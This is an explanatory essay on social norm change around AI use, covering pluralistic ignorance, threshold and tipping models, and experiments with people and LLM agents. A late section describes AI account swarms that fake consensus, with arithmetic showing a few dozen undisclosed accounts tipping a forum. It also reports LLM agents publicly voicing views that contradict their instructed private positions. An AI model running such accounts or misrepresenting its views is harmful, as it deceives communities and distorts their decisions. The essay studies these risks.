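Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, measured separately how people expect to be judged for using AI and how others judge those who use it. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to disclose which tool they had used. In the second,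 1,215 people rated descriptions of employees. They judged employees who had help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who had help from a colleague or no help.

Reif and colleagues conclude that people are right to expect a bad reaction, though their later experiments show exceptions. They asked 1,718 people to choose between job candidates who used AI daily and those who never did, and tied participants' pay to the chosen candidate's performance. People who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, but frequent users were more likely to choose daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI.

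Criticism of AI use also depends on the kind of work. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports much less criticism of people who used AI to write code or organise schedules than of people who used it for social tasks. Even for code, though, *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers shown identical code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed that AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

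An accurate expectation can therefore become mistaken without anybody hiding anything. If most members of a programming forum start using AI, they will probably judge other AI users less harshly, and a member who still expects contempt will be out of date. *Inspired or entitled?*, a recent study of reactions to coworkers' AI-assisted performance, makes the related point that knowing someone uses AI tools reveals less about them as the tools become standard practice.

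Reif told Dolan that the evaluators in the experiments were reporting first impressions of people they did not know, so a forum regular with years of good answers might fare better. The evidence also covers only people who use AI in their own work. It doesn't show what happens to a member who argues for admitting labelled AI accounts, which is the question in the invented forum.

### Regret after going against the norm

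Expected regret, as well as fear of disapproval, can lead people to conform. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in the UK to imagine starting work at a consulting firm. The new employee has to write a market analysis and notices that colleagues, or the manager, usually ask a senior analyst for help. In other versions, they usually ask an AI tool. The employee then chooses one of the two, and the client ends up unhappy. The 245 participants in the final sample rated how much they regretted the choice on a five-point scale. The table averages the versions with colleagues and with a manager, weighted by the number of participants in each.

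| What the employee did | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI tool | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Asked the senior analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Kornowicz and colleagues report that going against the norm increased regret after a failure, but nearly all of the increase came from people who had used AI. These users felt about 0.4 points less regret when others also used it than when others did not. People who asked the analyst instead felt only 0.06 points more regret in an office that used AI than in one that did not.

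Every version of the story ended badly and no participant made a real choice, so the experiment shows how people explain a failure to themselves, not how they would decide beforehand. The story described only what others did, not what they approved of. Participants could not have been wrong about the norm, because the story stated it. The study therefore identifies another reason to follow a norm, but doesn't show whether people in real offices perceive the norm correctly.

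### A model of speaking up and staying silent

Gavrilets and colleagues put several of these pressures into one equation. A person chooses whether to support a new norm publicly (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or do neither (x = 0), and picks whichever gives the highest value of

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

The term bx is the practical benefit of acting on the new norm, and c|x| is the penalty for taking either side in public. The person's private attitude, y, runs from −1 (fully for the old norm) to 1 (fully for the new), and k₁yx is the comfort of acting on one's own opinion or the discomfort of acting against it. The person's belief about the group's average attitude is ỹ (pronounced "y-tilde"), and k₂ỹx is the social reward for siding with what others seem to think. A person who stays silent always scores zero.

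Suppose a member moderately favours admitting AI accounts (y = 0.4) but thinks the forum is against them (ỹ = −0.3). There is no practical benefit (b = 0), and others' opinions count twice as much as the member's own (k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 1). Speaking in favour is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 − c, or −0.1 − c, and speaking against is worth 0.1 − c. The table gives the results for two costs of speaking (c), and then for when the member learns that the forum is evenly divided (ỹ = 0).

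| Cost of speaking | Belief about others | In favour | Silent | Against | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | Speaks against own view |
| 0.15 | −0.3 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 | Stays silent |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.25 | Speaks in favour |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.35 | Speaks in favour |

If a silent supporter mistakenly believes that the forum leans against, making it easier to speak turns them into a public opponent, because they can now easily join the apparent majority. Partly correcting the belief is enough to change this. With speaking made easier, the member speaks in favour as soon as ỹ rises above −0.15, while still thinking that the forum leans slightly against.

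After each round, people's private attitudes and their beliefs about others both change. Attitudes shift towards what the person has just done, because acting against one's opinion is uncomfortable. Beliefs about others shift towards the person's own attitude, because people assume others resemble them. Both also shift towards the average behaviour observed among those who have taken a side, and towards the new norm if it has practical benefits.

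Ignoring other influences, if the member's attitude moves a tenth of the way towards their last action each round, speaking once against the AI accounts lowers it from 0.4 to 0.26, and staying silent lowers it to 0.36. A private majority can weaken while its members wait for someone else to speak, much as the Princeton men came to accept a norm they had only imagined.

The observed average counts only people who have publicly taken a side. If 120 forum members have publicly supported AI accounts and 180 have opposed them, the average is (120 − 180) ÷ 300, or −0.2. Everyone who relies on this average will conclude that the forum opposes AI accounts, although 60% of members would accept them.

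The model also produces pluralistic ignorance when everybody is honest. At first, too few people change their minds and then their behaviour for others to notice, so people's beliefs about each other's attitudes lag behind the attitudes themselves. The gap grows, then shrinks as more people switch. Two careful surveys of one forum taken months apart could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether its members misjudge each other.

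### Tight and loose cultures

How long the gap lasts depends on what Gavrilets and colleagues call cultural tightness. In a tight culture, norms are strict and breaking them has serious consequences. People act mainly on what they think others approve of (a large k₂), and learn little from others' behaviour because it may not reflect those people's opinions. In a loose culture, people act more on their own attitudes (a large k₁) and treat others' behaviour as good evidence of their opinions.

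In the simulations, the gap between attitudes and beliefs rises quickly to a high peak in loose societies and then closes. In tight societies it is smaller but lasts longer, and more people stay silent. Pressure from others can keep an old norm alive in tight societies, but a new norm with a practical benefit eventually spreads further there than in loose ones, because the pressure to conform starts to favour it. In loose societies, people with deep convictions go on following the old norm.

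An online community with detailed rules and quick sanctions, such as Wikipedia, might behave more like a tight culture than a casual chat server does. This is a guess, because the theory of tightness comes from comparisons between nations.

Gavrilets and colleagues drew the model's parameters from assumed distributions and linked them to tightness with simple formulas chosen on theoretical grounds. They did not fit the model to any data, on AI or otherwise. A step in the model also has no fixed length. By their estimate, 500 steps could mean 50 to 100 days for recycling, which people do several times a day, or 10 to 40 years for attitudes to abortion. So the model can't forecast when a forum's members will change their minds, or how many will.

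The equation also leaves out unrepresentative samples and the effects of ranking algorithms, which may matter most online, and assumes that everyone observes everyone else. In the basic model, people's misjudgments of each other eventually disappear, but when the researchers added a social network, small pockets of people could go on misjudging each other indefinitely. The equation is most useful for working out what might happen if one pressure changed while the others stayed the same.

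### People who dislike an AI participant and say nothing

Reversing the signs in the worked example gives a member who dislikes an AI participant (y = −0.4) but thinks others are content with it (ỹ = 0.3). This person stays silent at the higher cost of speaking and praises the AI at the lower one. Meetings with an AI note-taker seem likely to include such people, because objecting means interrupting the meeting and perhaps criticising the colleague who invited the software, while everyone else's silence looks like agreement.

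Current designs would make private objections to AI participants hard to notice. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an AI agent that listens to a Zoom discussion, reads the shared document and speaks. The agent follows what the paper calls the norm of AI note-takers, where it announces itself and participants consent by joining. Someone who dislikes the agent but has to attend the meeting therefore counts as consenting. In one mode, the agent raises a virtual hand and the group decides whether to let it speak, but anyone who wants to refuse must do so in front of the others.

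There is little evidence that people misjudge their colleagues in this way. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked 41 people whether they would agree to have their meetings recorded for the minutes. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Twelve people gave confidential or personal data as a reason against recording, and four described a vaguer discomfort. These answers show that a few people were uneasy, but they don't show what those people thought their colleagues felt.

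*Are We On Track?* (2025) tested an AI prompt that interrupted meetings when the discussion seemed to drift from its goals. Six of eleven participants who had used the prompt or brought up being monitored this way feared that it would judge them or call them out, which could make them less confident about sharing ideas. This fear gives people a reason to say less in general, even if they have no mistaken beliefs about anyone else.

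The study of attitudes in the *Journal of Applied Social Psychology* found that people made the opposite error, underestimating how positive others were about AI. The regret experiment suggests that declining to use AI in an office that favours it may bring little penalty. But social pressure can also push people towards AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that parents wanted unrestricted AI tools for their teenagers' education more when more other teenagers had them, and that such social forces raised what parents would pay by over 60%. Anxiety about being left behind could keep people using AI even if they would be happy for everyone to give it up.

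The Vassar students overestimated support for the view their college was known for. In a company that advertises its enthusiasm for AI, employees might likewise overestimate their colleagues' support for it, because they hear mainly from the enthusiasts. A team could check by privately asking each person who attends a regular meeting whether they want the AI note-taker there, and how many of the others they think do.

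## How to judge whether a community is near a tipping point

Asking each colleague privately about the AI note-taker would show whether most of them want it gone, but not whether they are about to act. People who know that others agree with them may still wait for somebody else to go first. To judge how close a group is to changing, we also need to know how many people will act early, and how many people the rest need to see act before they join in. This applies whether the change would admit AI participants or exclude them.

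### How thresholds decide the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the share of a group they must see join in before they will join too. His main example was a riot. Joining is safer in a large crowd, so a bold person might join a handful of rioters, while a cautious one might wait for a large majority. The idea applies to any either-or choice whose advantages or drawbacks depend on how many others make it, such as going on strike, walking out of a dull lecture or speaking up for AI accounts in a forum that seems hostile to them.

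Suppose we knew the thresholds in the invented forum. Out of every 100 members, 12 support the AI accounts openly whatever others do, 10 would join them once support reached 15%, and 38 would join at 25%. The other 40, who would privately refuse the accounts, would join only if support passed 60%. Support stays at 12% because that is too low to bring in anyone else.

Now a few of the 38 lose patience and speak up early.

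| Members who speak up early | Support at first | After the 10 respond | After the rest of the 38 respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Two | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Three | 15% | 25% | 60% |

One person in a hundred makes the difference between a change that fizzles out at 14% and one that ends with a public majority.

Granovetter wrote the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops wherever F(r) equals r. In the forum, it can stop at 12% or 60%, so the same members with the same opinions can settle at either level. *Modelling social norms*, a review of such models, also notes that one group can have several resting points.

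In a nearly identical forum where the 38 would wait for 26% support instead of 25%, three early speakers would bring in the 10, and support would stop at 25%. No survey could reliably tell the two forums apart. Granovetter gives the example of a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first rioter sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and eventually everyone riots. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, only one person riots. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, though they differ by one person. A moderator who sees a neighbouring forum embrace AI accounts should likewise be slow to conclude that its members like AI more.

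The level of public support is just as poor a guide to how far away a change is. Another forum might also have 12 open supporters, but its 48 other willing members might all wait until 40% of the forum openly supports the change. That forum would need 28 early speakers instead of three, though it would look the same to a visitor. So a forum stuck at 25% may be further from a majority than one at 12%.

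A moderator could ask members, "Out of every 100 members, how many would have to support this openly before you did?" Few people have ever had reason to work out their answer. Even if they all answered accurately, a random sample of 400 would measure the 12% only to within about three points, which is all that separates this forum from a public majority.

The average threshold is also a poor guide to whether a community is near a tipping point. Granovetter calculated how many of 100 people would join a riot if their thresholds averaged 25 and followed a bell curve. When the thresholds varied little, about six people or fewer rioted. Once their standard deviation, a measure of variation, passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. A more varied crowd with the same average includes more people who are willing to go first.

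A change of this kind is also hard to undo. If thresholds work the same way in reverse, the 38 will keep supporting the AI accounts as long as support stays at 25% or above. Thirty-six of the 60 supporters would have to withdraw of their own accord before the others followed, although it took only three to start the change. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* presents a refined version of the original model, which also produces sudden shifts that do not simply reverse. A community that tries out a new practice for a month may therefore find it hard to go back.

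### Acting out of turn

Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes joined too early or dropped out for no reason. A little of this randomness made outcomes easier to predict, because a few people acting out of turn could carry a group over a small gap in its thresholds. It could also get a group started when everyone was keen but nobody would go first.

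So the difference between 25% and 26% may matter less in a real forum than in the arithmetic, and the forum's size matters more. Suppose each of the 38 has a 5% chance in any month of speaking up regardless of others. In a forum of 100 members, the chance that at least three of them do so is about 30%. In a forum of 1,000 with the same proportions, at least 30 of 380 would have to speak up, and the chance of that is only about 1%. If each person's chance rises from 5% to 10%, the chance of reaching the threshold rises to about 75% in the small forum and 93% in the large one. A small team can therefore tip by accident, while a large forum may hardly move for a long time and then almost certainly tip after a modest change in how freely people speak.

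### When the point is to match other people

For a convention, we can work out the threshold from the payoffs. Suppose contributors to a software project disclose AI assistance in a sentence somewhere in their change descriptions, and a few propose a standard tag that reviewers can search for. A disclosure is useful only if it is in the form the reviewer is looking for.

Let a be the payoff when two people match on the old practice, b the payoff when they match on the new one, and zero the payoff when they differ. If a share p of the others use the new practice, someone who keeps to the old one earns (1 − p)a on average, and someone who switches earns pb. Switching pays when pb is greater than (1 − p)a, which means when

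p > a/(a + b)

If the tag is somewhat more useful than the sentence, with a = 2 and b = 3, a contributor gains by switching when more than 2/5 (40%) of the others have switched. If the project has built its tools and habits around the sentence, so that a = 4 and b = 1, the threshold is 80%. If the two are equally useful, it is 50%.

The formula gives everyone the same threshold, so nobody would go first, however good the new practice was. For the practice to spread, somebody has to adopt it while they are still worse off for doing so. Researchers have mostly studied this with a committed minority, a group of people who keep to one behaviour whatever others do.

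### The naming experiment

Before 2018, estimates of how large a committed minority has to be to change a group's norm ranged from 10% of the group, in simulations of language, to 40%, in studies of women in politics and business. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. The software paired players at random and showed them a picture of a face, the same one in every round, and both typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though no total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was.

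Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates, players working for the researchers, then all began entering a different name, such as "Mary", and never gave it up. They made up between 15% and 35% of a group. The researchers paired each group that had less than 25% confederates with a group of the same size that had a larger share.

All five of the smaller minorities failed, including one of 21%. They won some converts, who later went back to the old name, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one. All five of the larger minorities succeeded. Those of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players, and one of 31% won over all of them. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

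The two names were equally good, so the coordination formula puts the break-even point at 50%, but half that number was enough because players could not see the whole group and had to judge from their recent partners. In Centola and colleagues' model, each player uses whichever name came up most often in their last 12 or so meetings, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of real choices. Suppose 25% of a group always enter the new name and everyone else enters the old one. By luck, a player will have seen the new name in at least seven of the last 12 meetings about 1.4% of the time, compared with about 0.5% if the minority is 21%. Each player who switches makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else, and above a certain point people switch faster than they switch back.

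The longer people's memories, the less often a chance run of meetings with the minority outweighs what they have seen before, so a larger minority is needed to tip the group. In the simulations, a minority of somewhat more than 10% could tip players who remembered four meetings, but it took about 40% to tip players who remembered 100. If that carries over to forums, a community with many newcomers should be easier to tip than one whose members have watched the same practice for ten years.

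The tipping point stayed at 24.2% in simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 people. Smaller groups vary more by chance and can't match that figure exactly, because in a group of 20, four people are 20% and five are 25%. When people had only a few contacts each, the tipping point was slightly lower but still above 20%. It fell below 10% when people valued the new name twice as much as the old one.

The simulations also show why a failed attempt does not prove that a minority is too small. In a simulated group of 1,000, minorities between 25% and 30% could need more time to win everyone over than the roughly 45 rounds the experimental groups played on average. However, the experiment favored the minority, because ordinary players did not care which name won and the confederates persisted despite losing money. Automated accounts could do this equally well. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is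 not a universal threshold.

### When a group stays stuck

Forum members usually care which side wins, and their preferences change over time. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes a game with both features, played by 1,020 students in 54 groups. In each round, players paired off and chose blue or green. At the start everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one at a time and in random order, players began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Players whose choices didn't match paid a penalty, which was larger the rarer their choice, so the first to try green paid the most.

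The researchers used no confederates, so anyone who started a change did so at their own expense. The players also knew how fast preferences would shift, so pluralistic ignorance is unlikely to explain why a group stayed with blue.

In this game, an ordinary player gains by following once the share of the group that has switched passes a break-even point. That point is one half minus half the ratio of the benefit of one's preferred colour to the maximum penalty. It is 43% when the benefit is 14% of the penalty, and 30% when the benefit is 40% of the penalty. The table shows the results for all nine versions of the game, with six groups in each.

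| Version of the game | Break-even share | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for not matching | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of which colour players preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
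| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first to choose the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues' threshold model has a critical value of about 35%. It predicts that groups below this value will change without help and groups above it will stay where they are. The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions.

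When players could set the penalty for failing to match, they raised it over time, even though lowering it would have made the change cheaper. Players who had just lost money by failing to match were especially likely to raise it. A harsher penalty protected them from the losses of a messy transition, but it kept the group with a colour that was worse for everyone. Something similar may happen in a forum where members privately agree that an old ban on AI-assisted posts is no longer useful, but are tired of arguments and respond harshly to anyone who reopens the subject.

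The poll didn't change anyone's payoffs, but five of six groups switched after it. With only six groups in each version, a difference between five and four could easily be chance, but a difference between five and none is hard to attribute to chance. Instant information about others' choices barely helped, apparently because it showed people who were willing to switch early how few others had joined them. A live counter showing 12% support for AI accounts could discourage early supporters in the same way.

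Those who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stuck with blue throughout. Groups of ten changed more often than groups of 20, but they took so long to do so that their members earned less than in any other version.

### Whether acceptance of AI works like this

Early one morning in September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the blue and green game, warns that this success is a special case. Drivers only want to do what other drivers do, and they all want this equally and keep wanting it. Choosing a standard tag for disclosing AI assistance is roughly this kind of problem. Deciding whether AI accounts may answer questions is different, because many members have opinions about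 it that don't depend on what others do. Someone who uses a forum for human company, for example, gains nothing by matching a majority that has stopped caring about it.

Researchers have made this mistake before with a far graver practice, female genital cutting, which is the injuring of girls' genitals for non-medical reasons. Development agencies spent millions on programmes that treated it as a coordination problem in which families cut their daughters because other families demanded cut wives for their sons. If that were true, either all or none of the families in a community would cut their daughters, and persuading enough families to stop publicly would lead the rest to stop.

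Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (2015), measured how common cutting was in 45 communities in Gezira, Sudan. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The researchers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls who were starting school, and doctors asked the girls a question during the usual medical examination. Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the others were spread across the middle of the range, with no gap between high and low. Cutting and non-cutting families often lived next door to each other.

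Families might still have been coordinating within separate marriage circles inside each community, so Efferson and colleagues measured the attitudes of 2,260 adults with a test of automatic associations, which is harder to fake than a survey answer. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but they found only one. This ruled out the simple picture of families trapped by one another's expectations. They do not say that marriage prospects are irrelevant, since some families in every community insisted on a match.

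Vogt told the University of Zurich that a public declaration against female genital cutting could have little effect on the remaining families, who have private reasons for cutting. It may only gather those who were already inclined to stop. Kudo, who compared Burkina Faso and Mali, suspected that cutting declined there because people's preferences changed, not because social pressure eased.

A large community can run a similar check on AI use. Suppose it has 20 subforums that set their own habits and share few members. If members mainly want to match one another, AI-assisted answers should be nearly absent in some subforums and routine in others, with few in between. If the subforums are spread evenly between those extremes, most members are probably following their own judgement, and a push that wins over a quarter of them may not spread further. The check assumes that habits in the subforums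 have had time to settle, and in most they have not.

Group identity can also hinder tipping. For *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a coordination game around the 2020 US presidential election. Each group had 12 players, either all Democrats or all Republicans. Players earned 200 points for matching their partner and 50 for not matching. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers began giving half of its players 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did.

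In some groups the two options were labeled with neutral symbols, @ and #, and in others with images of a triumphant Biden or a triumphant Trump. The images did not affect the payoffs, so players had no reason other than loyalty to care about them. The table gives the share of players who chose the new option at the end.

| Players | Neutral symbols | Partisan images |
|---|---|---|
| Those the researchers paid to switch | 94% | 66% |
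| Those with unchanged payoffs | 76% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, the change spread to most of the players who hadn't been paid to change. With partisan images, a third of the players offered extra money to change turned it down, few others followed, and the groups kept failing to match until the end. The images had also made the groups settle faster at the beginning, so a norm tied to identity formed quickly but was hard to change.

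Nobody has run this experiment with AI, but the conditions for a similar result are easy to imagine. Wikipedia's aim of a purely human-written corpus can be a rule about quality or a statement about who Wikipedians are. "We write our own answers here" and "we use the best tools" can also become statements of identity. In the commentary, Efferson points out that the thresholds of a community divided like this will fall into two clusters. If half the members would accept AI accounts after seeing 10% support and the other half only after seeing 90%, support will rise to 50% and stay there, with no tipping point between the two thresholds. If each side also defines itself against the other, winning over one may harden the other. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a similar result for green behaviour, where the same intervention can tip a population, do little or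 provoke a backlash, depending on what people want and what they would have to give up.

### Why 25% is not a constant

The percentages in this literature look comparable but measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Open support at which the change spreads in the invented forum | Thresholds chosen for the example |
| About 25% | Size of a minority that never gives way | Two equally good names, and a memory of about 12 meetings |
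| About 35% | Highest break-even share at which groups change without help | Players who come to prefer the new option, and no planted minority |
| 50%, and not enough | Share of players the researchers paid to switch | Options linked to party loyalty |

The naming experiment measured how many stubborn people it takes to move others who don't care. The 35% in the colour game describes how strongly the payoffs favour the old norm, not a share of people. A moderator who reads that "25% is enough" and concludes that 250 supporters can tip a forum of 1,000 is assuming that the supporters will never give up, that other members have short memories and no opinions, and that everyone meets everyone else.

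The research is more reliable about which conditions favor a change than about how close a community is to tipping. A change becomes more likely if the new practice is clearly better for most people, penalties for trying it are low, people expect others to follow, and nobody's identity depends on the old practice. A forum can at least judge whether these conditions are improving.

### Signs that a change may be coming

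Some norms change without warning. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshaking, which became inappropriate almost at once after COVID-19 broke out. Other changes build from within. Ecologists have statistical warning signs of sudden shifts in lakes and climates, and Andreoni and colleagues proposed using experiments like theirs to test whether such signs also work for human groups. Until someone does, moderators have to rely on signs that make sense in theory but have no track record, three of which are fairly easy to observe.

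The most measurable sign is a growing difference between subgroups. If support for AI accounts used to be 10% to 15% in every subforum and now ranges from 5% to 60%, the old norm has weakened in some of them. But Granovetter showed that subgroups can diverge by chance. He imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose people have evenly spread thresholds. In 37% of the crowds nobody would be willing to start a riot, and in another 14% one person would start and nobody would follow, although in a crowd that exactly matched the city everyone would riot. Similarly, if we drew subforums of 100 at random from a large community with our forum's thresholds, and members watched only their own subforum, support would rise to near 60% in about one in seven subforums and stop below 25% in the others, without anyone's opinion having changed.

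The difference may also be permanent. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, found that a model in which people conform to common clusters of opinion often fits human decisions better than one in which they conform to the average. In simulations, the cluster model also often produced faster shifts towards the extremes. Subforums that are moving apart may therefore be settling into two different norms. A wider change is more plausible if several of the subforums in the middle have moved from low to high support within a few months, and none has moved back, than if they have stayed in the middle all along.

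Another sign is that members stop imposing sanctions, for instance when an obviously AI-written answer no longer draws a rebuke. In the colour game, halving the maximum penalty while keeping the benefit the same lowers the break-even share from 43% to 36%, which is close to the level at which groups changed without help. Rebukes per visible breach are a better measure than total rebukes, which also fall when there are fewer breaches. But members may disapprove as strongly as ever and complain less because moderators ignored them, the keenest enforcers left, or AI-written text became harder to recognise. In the game, players who set their own penalties raised them while the old norm was losing its value to the group, so a burst of harsh rebukes may come from a confident majority or from one that is losing influence.

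Open dissent by a respected member attracts the most attention, and in theory it can matter a lot. Granovetter gave the example of a person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are among the rioters and friends count double, the perceived share is 52.5%, and the person joins. In the forum, suppose one respected member among the 38 speaks up for the AI accounts. If the others count that person as four ordinary members, perceived support rises to 15.5%, the 10 join in, and support grows to 60%. If they count that person as three, perceived support is 14.7% and nobody follows, so the outcome can depend on a difference in reputation too small for any moderator to measure.

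People who speak first are also unusual, as the colour game showed, so their dissent is weak evidence that others are ready to change. Offering a reward for going first produced a group of instigators in all six groups, but only three groups switched. The evidence is stronger when a second and third respected member who have enforced the old norm voice the same dissent over the following weeks and don't take it back after a cold reply. Persistence matters because the small minorities in the naming experiment also won converts, but all of those converts went back to the old name.

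## How to check that apparent agreement comes from people

A forum deciding whether to admit AI accounts may hear from AI accounts as well as people, and one person can run many of them. When two more members join a lone dissenter, a moderator may reasonably suspect that change is coming, but not if all three accounts have the same owner.

Manufactured consensus is apparent agreement that one or a few operators create through accounts that look independent. People did this by hand long before language models, but writing for dozens of accounts took a lot of work. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI removes much of that work. They warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision.

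The record of older campaigns is less alarming. Schroeder and colleagues themselves point out that the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". But these judgements concern national politics, where an operator has to reach millions of people, far more than in a forum.

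### What forty extra accounts can do

The invented forum has 120 open supporters of the AI accounts, 100 members who would join them at 15% support and 380 who would join at 25%. The 400 objectors would go along only above 60%. Suppose someone registers 40 accounts that all post in favour, and nobody realises they belong to one person.

| Stage | Real supporters | Extra accounts | Visible support |
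|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 120 | 0 | 12.0% |
| The extra accounts post | 120 | 40 | 15.4% |
| The 100 join | 220 | 40 | 25.0% |
| The 380 join | 600 | 40 | 61.5% |
| The 400 objectors go along | 1,000 | 40 | 100% |

If 30 real members had spoken up early instead, support would have stopped at 60%. The extra accounts push support just past 60%, and the forum looks unanimous although two members in five object. With 39 accounts, support would have stopped just short of 25%. Real thresholds are never this tidy, but a small number of accounts can matter whenever many members are waiting to see slightly more support before they join in.

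An open poll is easy to distort because few people vote in it. If only the 120 open supporters and 180 open opponents vote, 40% are in favour. The 40 accounts raise that to 47%, and 61 accounts would produce a majority. If all 1,000 members voted, the 40 accounts would raise support only from 60% to 61.5%.

An operator who wanted to keep AI accounts out could do the same in reverse. Members would then see 220 opponents and 120 supporters and underestimate acceptance even more than they already do.

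The moderator who wrote to computer etiquette about removing an AI-written post may have seen a small version of this. Soon after the removal, a group of new accounts wrote in support of the member. The moderator took them for bots, but the member might have asked friends to help.

### Conventions among AI agents

AI accounts can also create a false impression of agreement when nobody is directing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 AI agents play a version of Centola's naming game with ten letters to choose from. Each agent could see only its own last five meetings, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group. The researchers ran the game with four different models, and with each one the groups settled on a single letter.

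Some letters won far more often than others. When the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, agents that showed no preference on their own still tended, as a group, to settle on the same one. So forty accounts that run on the same model are not forty independent opinions, even if each has a different owner.

The researchers then added a committed minority that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group started with. The 2% came from groups of 48, where a single agent was enough. In one case the group abandoned its letter without any committed agents. Centola's human groups tipped at about 25%, but there is no single threshold for AI agents, and the models tested are now more than two years old.

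Letters carry no moral weight, so this experiment is about conventions. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) simulated something closer to pluralistic ignorance. In each run, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a neighbourhood plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The instructions gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy privately and the other four agents reasons to support it. YS ran 100 scenarios on each of eight models.

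Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the opposing agents made neutral or supportive public statements. Part of this came from the instructions, which told them that others seemed to be in favour and that they should try to fit in. Without either instruction, the range was still 52% to 92%. YS identified opposition by keywords, which agreed with human judgement in 82% of the cases checked and tended to underestimate conformity.

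One agent then voiced serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. Public opposition rose by more than 30 points in at most 26% of the scenarios with seven of the models, and in 48% with GPT-4o. In further trials, the dissenting agent announced that 80% of the group had opposed the policy in an anonymous poll, and the results were erratic. The share of scenarios with such a rise fell to 25% for GPT-4o and rose from 9% to 36% for Llama 3.3, while public opposition among Kimi-K2.7 agents didn't move in any scenario.

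If AI participants in a forum behave like this, they will tend to repeat whichever view is already loudest, and members will mistake the repetition for support. But the agents' "private" opinions came from their instructions, and no people took part in either experiment, so the results don't show how members would respond to such accounts or whether the agents would follow people as readily as they followed one another.

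### Groups that mix people and AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents together. Each group had 24 players, who met in random pairs for 40 rounds. Partners each described the same abstract shape in one sentence, and they earned more the closer their sentences were in meaning. The researchers told people that a partner might be a person or an AI, but not how many AI agents there were. The table shows how similar the descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

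| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

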